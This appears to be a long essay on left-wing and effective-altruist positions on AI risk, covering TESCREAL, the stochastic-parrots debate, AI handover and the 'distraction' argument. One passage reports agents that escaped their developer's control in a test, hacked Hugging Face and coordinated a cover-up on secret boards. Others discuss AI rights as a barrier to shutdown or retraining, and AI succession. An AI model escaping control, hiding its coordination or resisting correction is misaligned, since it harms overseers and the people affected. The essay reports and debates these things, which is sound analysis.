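The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, criticise longtermism through its ancestry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism: technology should lift people beyond illness, ageing and the limits of the human mind.
- Extropianism and cosmism: we should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of posthuman minds.
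- Singularitarianism: people will soon build an intelligence greater than their own.
- Rationalism: people can learn to reason and decide much better. This community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky.
- Effective altruism and longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper in which she and Torres ask why companies are trying to build AGI. They trace much of the ambition to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices came with it. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, draws the comparison with eugenics from an interview with the investor Peter Thiel. When a journalist asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated, eventually said yes, and then said he wanted technology to transform people into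 immortal beings. The eugenicists favoured some groups within the human species, whereas the people Torres criticises want to replace or remake the whole species.

Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, concludes from the later part of this history that longtermism is older than effective altruism. In Crary's account, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom joined an Extropian email list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, and in 2003 he argued that settling space would be so valuable that reducing threats to it should be our top moral priority. Yudkowsky, who was on the same list, wrote a post about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave the movement that name. MacAskill did not coin the term "longtermism" until 2017. Crary also complains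 that Ord and MacAskill's books on longtermism never mention transhumanism.

These people are connected, and a shared email list is decent evidence of influence. The link to eugenics is weaker. Eugenicists and transhumanists both want to improve human beings, but eugenicists persuaded governments to sterilise people against their will, and a transhumanist can hope for a longer life without wanting to force anything on anyone.

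Even if every link in longtermism's family tree holds, the view could still be true, because people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons. Philosophers do, however, take seriously debunking arguments, which use the origin of a belief to undermine it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the best-known version, according to which natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that makes them unreliable. A debunking argument against longtermism would have to show that the view's origin explains why people hold it, that this origin has little to do with whether the view is true, and that there is no good independent reason to hold it.

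Parfit's broken bottle example gives an independent reason to care about future people, one that people can accept without having heard of the Extropians. The family tree of these ideas gives more reason to doubt the third premise, especially when the extra people are digital minds around distant stars. People who grew up dreaming of that future might well find it more valuable than others do, so perhaps they should trust their enthusiasm less.

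The left also has historical links to eugenics. Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw, two of the leading Fabian socialists in Britain, both supported it, but few people think that this is an argument against left-wing policies such as the minimum wage.

Gebru and Torres also have an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on the ancestry of the ideas behind it. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job against the requirements of that job, but nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI, so companies shouldn't treat building it as an unquestioned goal. Yudkowsky, whom they include in that ancestry, also wants to stop it from being built. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) describes plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence young progressives entering Congress after the midterm elections, and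 lists "the out-of-control AI race", a concern AI safety lobbyists share, among the problems incoming Democrats need to deal with.

### Who needs longtermism to worry about AI?

Longtermism faces serious objections, and many on the left will never accept it. Whether they should still care about extinction from AI depends on how many lives would be saved, on average, by reducing the risk by a given amount.

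| Cut in the risk of extinction | Counting 8 billion people alive now | Counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

On the figures Freiman used, GiveWell's donors save roughly one life for every $10,000, so a donor with a billion dollars could expect to save about 100,000 people through the charities GiveWell recommends. If AI safety research with the same budget reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, only 8,000 of the people now alive, and the donor should choose the charities unless future people count. The two options break even at a reduction of one in 80,000. If the research reduces the risk by more than that, the donor should choose it even if future people don't count.

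No one knows how much risk a billion dollars of research removes, but researchers have estimated the total risk, and they put it far above one in a million. More than half of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites put it at 10% or higher, and he thinks the numbers would probably be higher now. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number", and in April 2024 he put the existential threat above 50%. Bensinger and colleagues, who work with Yudkowsky, expect extinction if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, reports in *Handing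 over humanity* (2026) that people there discuss the probability constantly and that many put it at 10% or more.

These figures are judgements, and people who fear AI may be more inclined to publish them. But even if 10% is ten times too high, a 1% chance of extinction still means 80 million expected deaths. Almost any government would act on a 1% chance of losing its whole population, whether or not it cared about people in the distant future.

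The case for worrying about AI therefore depends on longtermism only if the danger is small or distant. A one-in-a-million risk might not justify much public spending unless future people count, and a danger that couldn't arise for 200 years threatens nobody alive today. A socialist who rejects longtermism but accepts Hinton's lower figure should be about as alarmed as Hinton.

Longtermism greatly affects how long people should be willing to wait for AI. Around 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might help doctors save some of them. Suppose, far too generously, that it would save them all from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then allow 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If only the living count, that delay would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. A 20-year pause that cut the risk by one point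 would save 80 million living people in expectation but allow up to 1.2 billion deaths, so someone who cared only about the living should oppose it. A longtermist who counts 100 trillion expected lives would accept it without hesitation.

### Could a machine have a claim on us?

The left and effective altruists are furthest apart on whether AI systems themselves could deserve moral concern. Effective altruists have taken the possibility seriously for years, as an extension of their concern for animals. If a being's species is no reason to ignore its suffering, it isn't obvious why being made of silicon should be. Most of them think the answer depends on whether an AI has experiences. Qureshi and Wiblin interviewed the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who suggests that this may be the wrong test. A creature on the sea floor that experiences nothing but a faint brightness might be conscious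 and still not deserve moral concern. But a being with real desires could arguably be better or worse off depending on whether they were fulfilled, and Mogensen thinks that having desires might not require any experience.

A socialist could arrive at a similar worry by thinking about exploitation. A machine that has desires, works all day for a company's profit and can't quit fits the usual description of an exploited worker rather well. But socialists also have particular reasons to be suspicious of claims made for machines. The company that owns the machines would speak for them and could make more whenever it liked. If every copy of a program had the same claim as a citizen, the owner of a large data centre could create more claimants than a country has citizens. In any case, as Crary says, projections of digital wellbeing in some future utopia do not excuse the harm that AI companies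 do to people now.

Some people in AI safety also oppose rights for AI. In December 2026, the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode titled *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. If people may not switch off or retrain a system without its consent, they have given up the main ways of correcting it.

### Happier successors

In his AI Frontiers essay "Suicidal Compassion", Dan Hendrycks bases his warning about effective altruists at AI companies on an argument against total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Suppose that AIs can feel, that they get more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy, and that they can multiply almost without limit. Under the theory, the best use of any resource would then be to run more happy AIs rather than to support people. Hendrycks thinks that engineers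 might build what critics of utilitarianism have long called a "utility monster", an imagined being so good at turning resources into pleasure that, under the theory, it ought to get everything.

He shows that some philosophers have got quite close to this conclusion. Carl Shulman and Bostrom prefer the name "super-beneficiary", and they describe a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and people keep 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. That share would include at least ten million stars in our galaxy alone, but it may be worth little if somebody else can take it back. Bostrom's former institute also sometimes distinguished threats to "earth-originating intelligent life" from threats to humans. If people disappeared and blissful AIs spread across the galaxy, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly one for earth-originating intelligent life.

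Hendrycks relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, not survey results, and they cover AI professionals rather than effective altruists. Hendrycks also concedes that perhaps none of the influential people he has in mind would endorse extinction. But he fears that if the public voted to keep humans in charge, a utilitarian might think this so harmful to future AIs that it was worth releasing a system able to take control, even at some risk to everyone's life.

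Effective altruists reply that they take human extinction seriously and have spent more than a decade trying to prevent it. They add that wanting happy successors is no reason to rush AI development. There is no reason to expect an AI that escaped its makers' control to aim at anyone's happiness, including its own, and AIs might feel nothing, or suffer. They also argue that disliking what a principle implies doesn't refute the principle, since slave owners disliked what equal concern implied.

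These answers are good as long as nobody can control advanced AI or tell whether it feels anything. If researchers solved both problems, Hendrycks's dilemma would return, and someone who cared only about total wellbeing would have to choose the machines. The intuition of neutrality offers a way to avoid that conclusion. It holds that it is no loss when a happy being never comes into existence. If that is right, we have no reason to make way for trillions of blissful AIs that nobody has built. AIs that already existed could still have claims, but so would the people they might displace. Longtermists who reject the intuition, and think extinction astronomically bad because of the happy lives it would prevent, have the same reason to find succession by AI tempting.

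Hendrycks's own alternative, which he calls Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This protects humanity from its machines, since we are more closely connected to each other than to them. But it also gives up the premise that effective altruists and socialists both started from, because a stranger in Nairobi would count for less than a cousin. Few people on the left would want to give that up. They can instead argue that people have a right to govern themselves, and that nobody may take that right away, however much happiness it would create elsewhere.

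Effective altruists disagree about this right, and late in 2026 the argument became public under the name "handover", which means that humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. Supporters of succession, by contrast, would accept humanity's disappearance. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

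Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared, so the figure is best read as an impression. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denies that he or the company wants handover, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with his other public statements. Mowshowitz complains that the companies reject handover without having a better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligent AI. A socialist with no opinion on whether machines can be happy could still agree with him, on the grounds that a few companies are making the decision and nobody else has a vote.

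## Whether AI is powerful enough to be dangerous

Arguments about handing the future to machines matter only if machines could become capable of running it, and many people on the left find that absurd. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked what the mechanism was supposed to be. In the Jacobin article *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) quotes Seymour and Robinson and disagrees with both.

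Much of the political quarrel between the left and effective altruists comes from a factual disagreement over whether AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Someone who thinks chatbots are a confidence trick has little reason to join a campaign for treaties to contain them.

### The sceptical argument

Put together from its various versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
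2. Something that only predicts words doesn't understand what they mean.
3. Something that doesn't understand can't match people at work that takes intelligence.
4. So AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and warnings of one are marketing.

The claims about prediction and understanding owe most to a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues about models such as GPT-3. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* concluded that these models had no access to meaning, because a language pairs forms (sounds or marks on a page) with meanings, and the models were trained only on text, which is all form. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because we are so used to working out what a speaker intends that we do it even when there is no speaker. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to their probabilities "without any reference to meaning".

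"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) did not argue that language models must be weak. It conceded that they had "bulldozed" tests of understanding, and it attributed part of the danger to their fluency, which could lead people to trust them too much or use them to do harm. In one of its examples, two researchers studying extremism asked GPT-3 about a Russian mercenary group and got back a detailed life story of its leader.

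Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote the paper, went further in *The AI Con*, a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They reject the idea that computers are about to surpass people at everything, and their publisher describes such fears as symptoms of corporate hype. They also expect AI to make jobs worse rather than replace them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects to the term itself, which John McCarthy coined in a grant proposal to tie together unrelated projects. She argues that grouping chess programs, translation software and chatbots together creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly.

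### What the training does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, it gives each possible next token a probability, and a program calculates a penalty from the probability p that it gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually −ln(p), which is about 1.6 if p was 0.2 and about 0.2 if p was 0.8. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across a large part of what people have written.

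Doing this task well is difficult. Suppose the text reads "the shop sold 17 loaves at £3 each and took £". A model that has learned only which words tend to appear near "loaves" will predict the next number badly, while one that has somehow learned to multiply will put most of its probability on 51. Nobody tells the model to learn multiplication, but learning it reduces the penalty.

Companies then train the model further. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper shows the difference this makes, using GPT-2, an old model that had been through only the first stage of training. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. Text on the internet often continues that way. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer the question instead. GPT-2 is also tiny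 by today's standards, as Piper admits, so some of the difference comes from its size.

Reinforcement learning changes the goal again. The model writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person or another model. In mathematics and programming, it can be software that checks whether the answer is right, so the model can learn methods that work even if few people have written them down.

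Some of Piper's readers replied that this merely shifts the probabilities, and that the finished model still predicts tokens. The model does still produce its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. But reinforcement learning changes those probabilities from an estimate of what would come next in an ordinary document into something closer to a policy for writing what scores well.

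Scott Alexander gives a different reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that the sceptics confuse what training rewards with how the resulting system works inside. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but people don't solve equations by thinking about reproduction. He adds that the brain may itself learn largely by predicting its next sensory input. That is only a theory, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he also gives an example from inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral in six dimensions, and compares that with the length of the line by rotating the spiral. Claude learned this method of counting by being trained to predict the next token.

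### A parrot that proves theorems

Bender has written that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If she means that meaning requires a body, or a life among other speakers, she may be right, and nothing an AI system achieves, in mathematics or elsewhere, could prove her wrong. But then we can't use her claim to predict what a system will fail to achieve, and it is compatible with a machine that outperforms every programmer without understanding anything.

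The sceptical argument therefore depends on inferring what AI can do from what it understands, and by 2026 that inference had failed in several fields. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on a large class of problems.

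A model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. These results also answer the 2021 paper's point about readers seeing meaning that isn't there. Scott Aaronson, who helped to pose the second conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that Lean has certified the proof. Lean is a program that checks every logical step, so the check doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation.

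AI has also become good at longer pieces of work. Agents (models that can use a computer and act over many steps) now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Some of its answers had looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions.

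Reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these, where someone can check the answer. Success at them doesn't show that AI can teach a class of seven-year-olds. Even in programming, colleagues may not want a solution just because it runs. The best model in Anthropic's November comparison scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the changes an AI writes. So the sceptics may still be right about many jobs.

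Unfortunately, breaking into computers is also easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had planned the attack, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built. The agents were persistent and well coordinated, though not superhumanly intelligent. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

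Her figure is an impression, not a measurement, and being able to hack a website is far from being able to kill everyone. Robinson was right to ask how an AI would do that. People who fear loss of control would answer that an AI able to break into computers could steal money and use it to hire people who don't know who is employing them, so it wouldn't need robots in a secret laboratory. No known incident has come close to this. But the agents did things that their makers had forbidden and failed to prevent, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents understood their own messages.

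### Are the warnings marketing?

The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, calls the AI version "doom marketing". Investors who hear that a product might end the world may conclude that it can at least do routine work, such as answering phones.

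There are good reasons to be suspicious of claims that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Silicon Valley spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies and the metaverse. Phillips lists predicted disasters that never happened, including the Y2K bug and a particle collider creating black holes that would swallow the earth. It also looks odd for chief executives to build a technology that they say might destroy the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, says that people new to the subject conclude that such executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

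A third explanation is that each company thinks a rival would build it anyway. In any case, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. An arms dealer who boasts that his missile can flatten a city may be lying, but the city's residents would still want someone to check his claim. The marketing theory also doesn't explain well why many people with nothing to sell issue warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Phillips names the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

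In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, written in the week of Coxon's resignation, Merchant (2026) gives a better version of the sceptical position, which doesn't depend on AI being weak. He accepts that the technology is sophisticated and could disrupt existing computer systems, but denies that it will exterminate us. He says that AI systems do harm because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". This explanation fits a government that uses AI to draw up a list of targets. It doesn't fit the agents at OpenAI, because nobody directed them to do what they did, and their instructions told them to stay off the web. OpenAI is still responsible for their actions, much as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites.

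Overstating AI's abilities also does harm. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that hype has pushed AI into war and health care before it was ready, and that people who don't know the technology tend to accept its mistakes. In a hospital, those mistakes can kill patients. People can also underestimate AI in the same year, sometimes even the same model, and a laboratory that does so can lose control of it.

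### A crash would not show that AI is weak

Sceptics often add that AI is a financial bubble. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "spicy autocomplete", thinks technology companies promote it mainly to persuade investors that they will keep growing. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that the bubble would burst and that the models' rapid improvement would stall.

One of these predictions can be true while another is false. A bubble exists when investors pay more for something than its future profits will justify. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres and expects to earn $15 billion a year from them, but three rivals with equally good models force it to cut prices until it earns $3 billion. Its shareholders could lose most of their money, while its models would be as capable as before. In this case, the crash happens because several companies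 have a powerful technology and compete to sell it cheaply. Similarly, the internet survived the failure of many internet companies after 2000.

Critics who call AI a bubble have a mixed record. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks the technology writer's claim that companies like Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything in a desperate attempt to revive a dying business. Between 2023 and 2025, annual profit rose from $84 billion to $129 billion at Google's parent company, and from $101 billion to $143 billion at Microsoft. Those profits are hard to reconcile with a dying business, but both companies sell plenty besides AI, so the figures don't show that the spending on data centres will pay off.

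The amount of investment isn't good evidence of AI's power either. Dan Kagan-Kans, a journalist who thinks the left underrates AI, asks sceptics to explain why investors would put trillions of dollars into mere autocomplete. But investors have put enormous sums into bad ideas before, such as American subprime mortgages. A crash would leave companies with less money to train new models, which might delay the dangers by some years, but it wouldn't be a good reason to think the dangers were imaginary.

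### Is the left missing out?

Kagan-Kans started the main public argument about this in February 2026 with *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He accused the left of persuading itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which had all described chatbots as machines that calculate, predict or rearrange words. He compared them to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is correct, and models do predict tokens, but neither fact is a measure of how large the effects will be.

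He explains this partly by where researchers work. Ó hÉigeartaigh told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress tend to leave universities for companies, which have the computing power they need. Those who remain are more sceptical on average. People on the left generally trust professors more than corporate employees, so they hear mostly from the sceptics. The move to companies probably makes the companies too optimistic as well.

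In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson dismissed the article, arguing that doing simple sums billions of times doesn't make them less simple, and that AI often fails to count the Rs in "strawberry". Neither point is strong, because single brain cells also do fairly simple things, and failing a test that a later model can pass isn't evidence of a permanent limit. Jackson's main question, who benefits from the technology, is a better one, but people can ask it whatever they think about how powerful AI is.

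Merchant replied at greater length in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls routinely showed Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Local coalitions were blocking data centres, majorities in several states supported AI laws, and the public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. He argued that left-wing critics had driven much of this, and suspected that people who accused the left of ignorance wanted to change the terms of a debate they were losing.

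This has held up well as a claim about public opinion. Merchant (2026) reports in *A generative election* that voters sided against data centres in all but one of the 41 local ballot measures on them in November 2026. But Kagan-Kans had complained that left-wing writers were wrong about what AI can do, and a vote can't settle that. People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills without having any opinion on whether AI can reason.

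In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sides with the critics over Merchant, although TechEquity, where she works, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI policy in California. She credits much of the left's success to the bad behaviour of AI companies and their billionaires. She thinks progressives talk too much about governance and too little about what AI means for people's children, relationships and sense of self. She writes that Steve Bannon made the most compelling case for regulation she had heard.

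Bracy also says that, politically, it doesn't matter whether machines are close to matching human intelligence, because AI is already reshaping society. That is true of some policies. A law that stops companies from sacking people by algorithm is worth having however capable the algorithm is. But independent tests of whether a model can escape its developer's control are needed only if models might be able to. If the left takes no view on how capable AI is, it will have trouble deciding which models a regulator should be able to stop.

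Kagan-Kans acknowledged that his charge was truer of magazines than of politicians. He described Bernie Sanders as "suddenly frantic" about AI, and Sanders later proposed to ban superintelligence. Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, doesn't accept the autocomplete view and worries that the left will refuse to use AI while its opponents use it. A survey of American political consultants found that 44% of Republicans used AI daily at work, compared with 28% of Democrats. Garrison Lovely began making the socialist case for taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously in 2024.

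Even left-wing magazines have come closer to the view that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. The Nation, which had once compared a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's, published Futrelle's attack on "AI risk deniers" in September. Three days later, Jacobin ran Phillips's article on how unions and state regulation can together confront the dangers of AI. Bender and Hanna have not changed their position. In November, the description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, included a complaint that leading Democrats were getting closer to "'AI safety' grifters". Merchant still doesn't believe that AI will kill us all, but he thinks that other people's fear of it may help the movement against the AI companies.

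## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Unlike Merchant, many critics on the left believe that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from the harm AI does now. This claim spread in the spring and summer of 2023, after two public warnings about AI.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research.

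Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the proposals, including watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They thought it dangerous to focus on an imagined utopia or apocalypse while companies exploited workers, took other people's data, spread large amounts of synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists and people who filter models' outputs.

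Their complaint that the letter addressed none of these harms is slightly unfair. The signatories did ask about propaganda and did say that unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions, but they didn't mention the artists or the workers.

The other warning was a single sentence, announced on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority and did not mention present harms. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The editors of *Nature* soon urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

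### Four claims in one

People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean any of four things:

- Public attention: people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or losing their jobs.
- Money: donors and governments pay for work on extinction that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
- Research talent: researchers who might have studied present harms study hypothetical ones.
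- Regulation: lawmakers and companies write rules for future systems and neglect the ones already in use.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and present harm, but money a foundation gives to work on one is no longer available for the other.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways attention to one field might affect the other. If the two compete for a fixed amount of attention, any that one gains is taken from the other. But a warning about extinction might also make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, and some of that interest could extend to present harms.

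Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms, and then double their coverage of extinction to 40. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 20 articles. If the total grows to 130, they gain 10, although their share of the coverage falls from 80% to 69%. In that second case, two people could disagree about whether extinction had distracted from present harms because one was looking at the number of articles and the other at the share.

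### What the argument assumes

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered the distraction claim from editorials, blogs and interviews and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
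3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet.
5. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

They find little support for any of these premises. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so by playing down dangers. As for steering, Google took its image generator offline in 2024 because its inaccurate and biased pictures of historical figures were an immediate embarrassment. According to whistleblowers, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop its staff from warning regulators.

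The last example proves little, because a company can keep its staff quiet about present risks and still prefer to discuss future ones in public. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Risto Uuk, a philosopher who co-wrote the analysis, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could distract people by talking abstractly about future systems while playing down current harms, and that some remedies compete. Removing bias and abuse from training data may help people now but do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a developer with one team to spare might have to choose. They still conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That seems fair, but they mostly show that other causes could explain the effects described in the argument's premises. They don't show how much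 attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### What people worry about after reading the headlines

The best evidence on public attention is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

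The researchers assigned people to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

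If talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms, people who read about extinction should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
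| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few would probably look statistically significant by chance.

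Only one of the seven results suggests that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, perhaps because losing a job seems minor compared with extinction. The result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on problems such as bias.

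These results make it hard to believe that a frightening article makes readers forget their other worries. They don't show what years of such articles would do. They also don't show how editors choose what to publish, because the researchers supplied the headlines. An editor with room for one story about AI might still choose one about extinction over one about a biased benefits system.

A rating scale also lets someone give both extinction and fraud nine out of ten, but a legislature with one free week can't spend the whole week on both. Hoes draws a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" concern about present ones.

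### Has safety taken the money?

In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) cite Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment research and complain that such research takes a substantial portion of the available funding. They worry that this leaves too little funding for more immediate problems, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions.

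Large sums for work on extinction risk don't show that work on AI's present harms has lost funding. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. The foundation also gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but didn't say when they would spend it.

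Foundations often plan their grants many months ahead, so these figures may partly reflect decisions from before the warnings. They also don't cover the period since 2023. But they are evidence against the idea that donors to AI ethics immediately changed sides.

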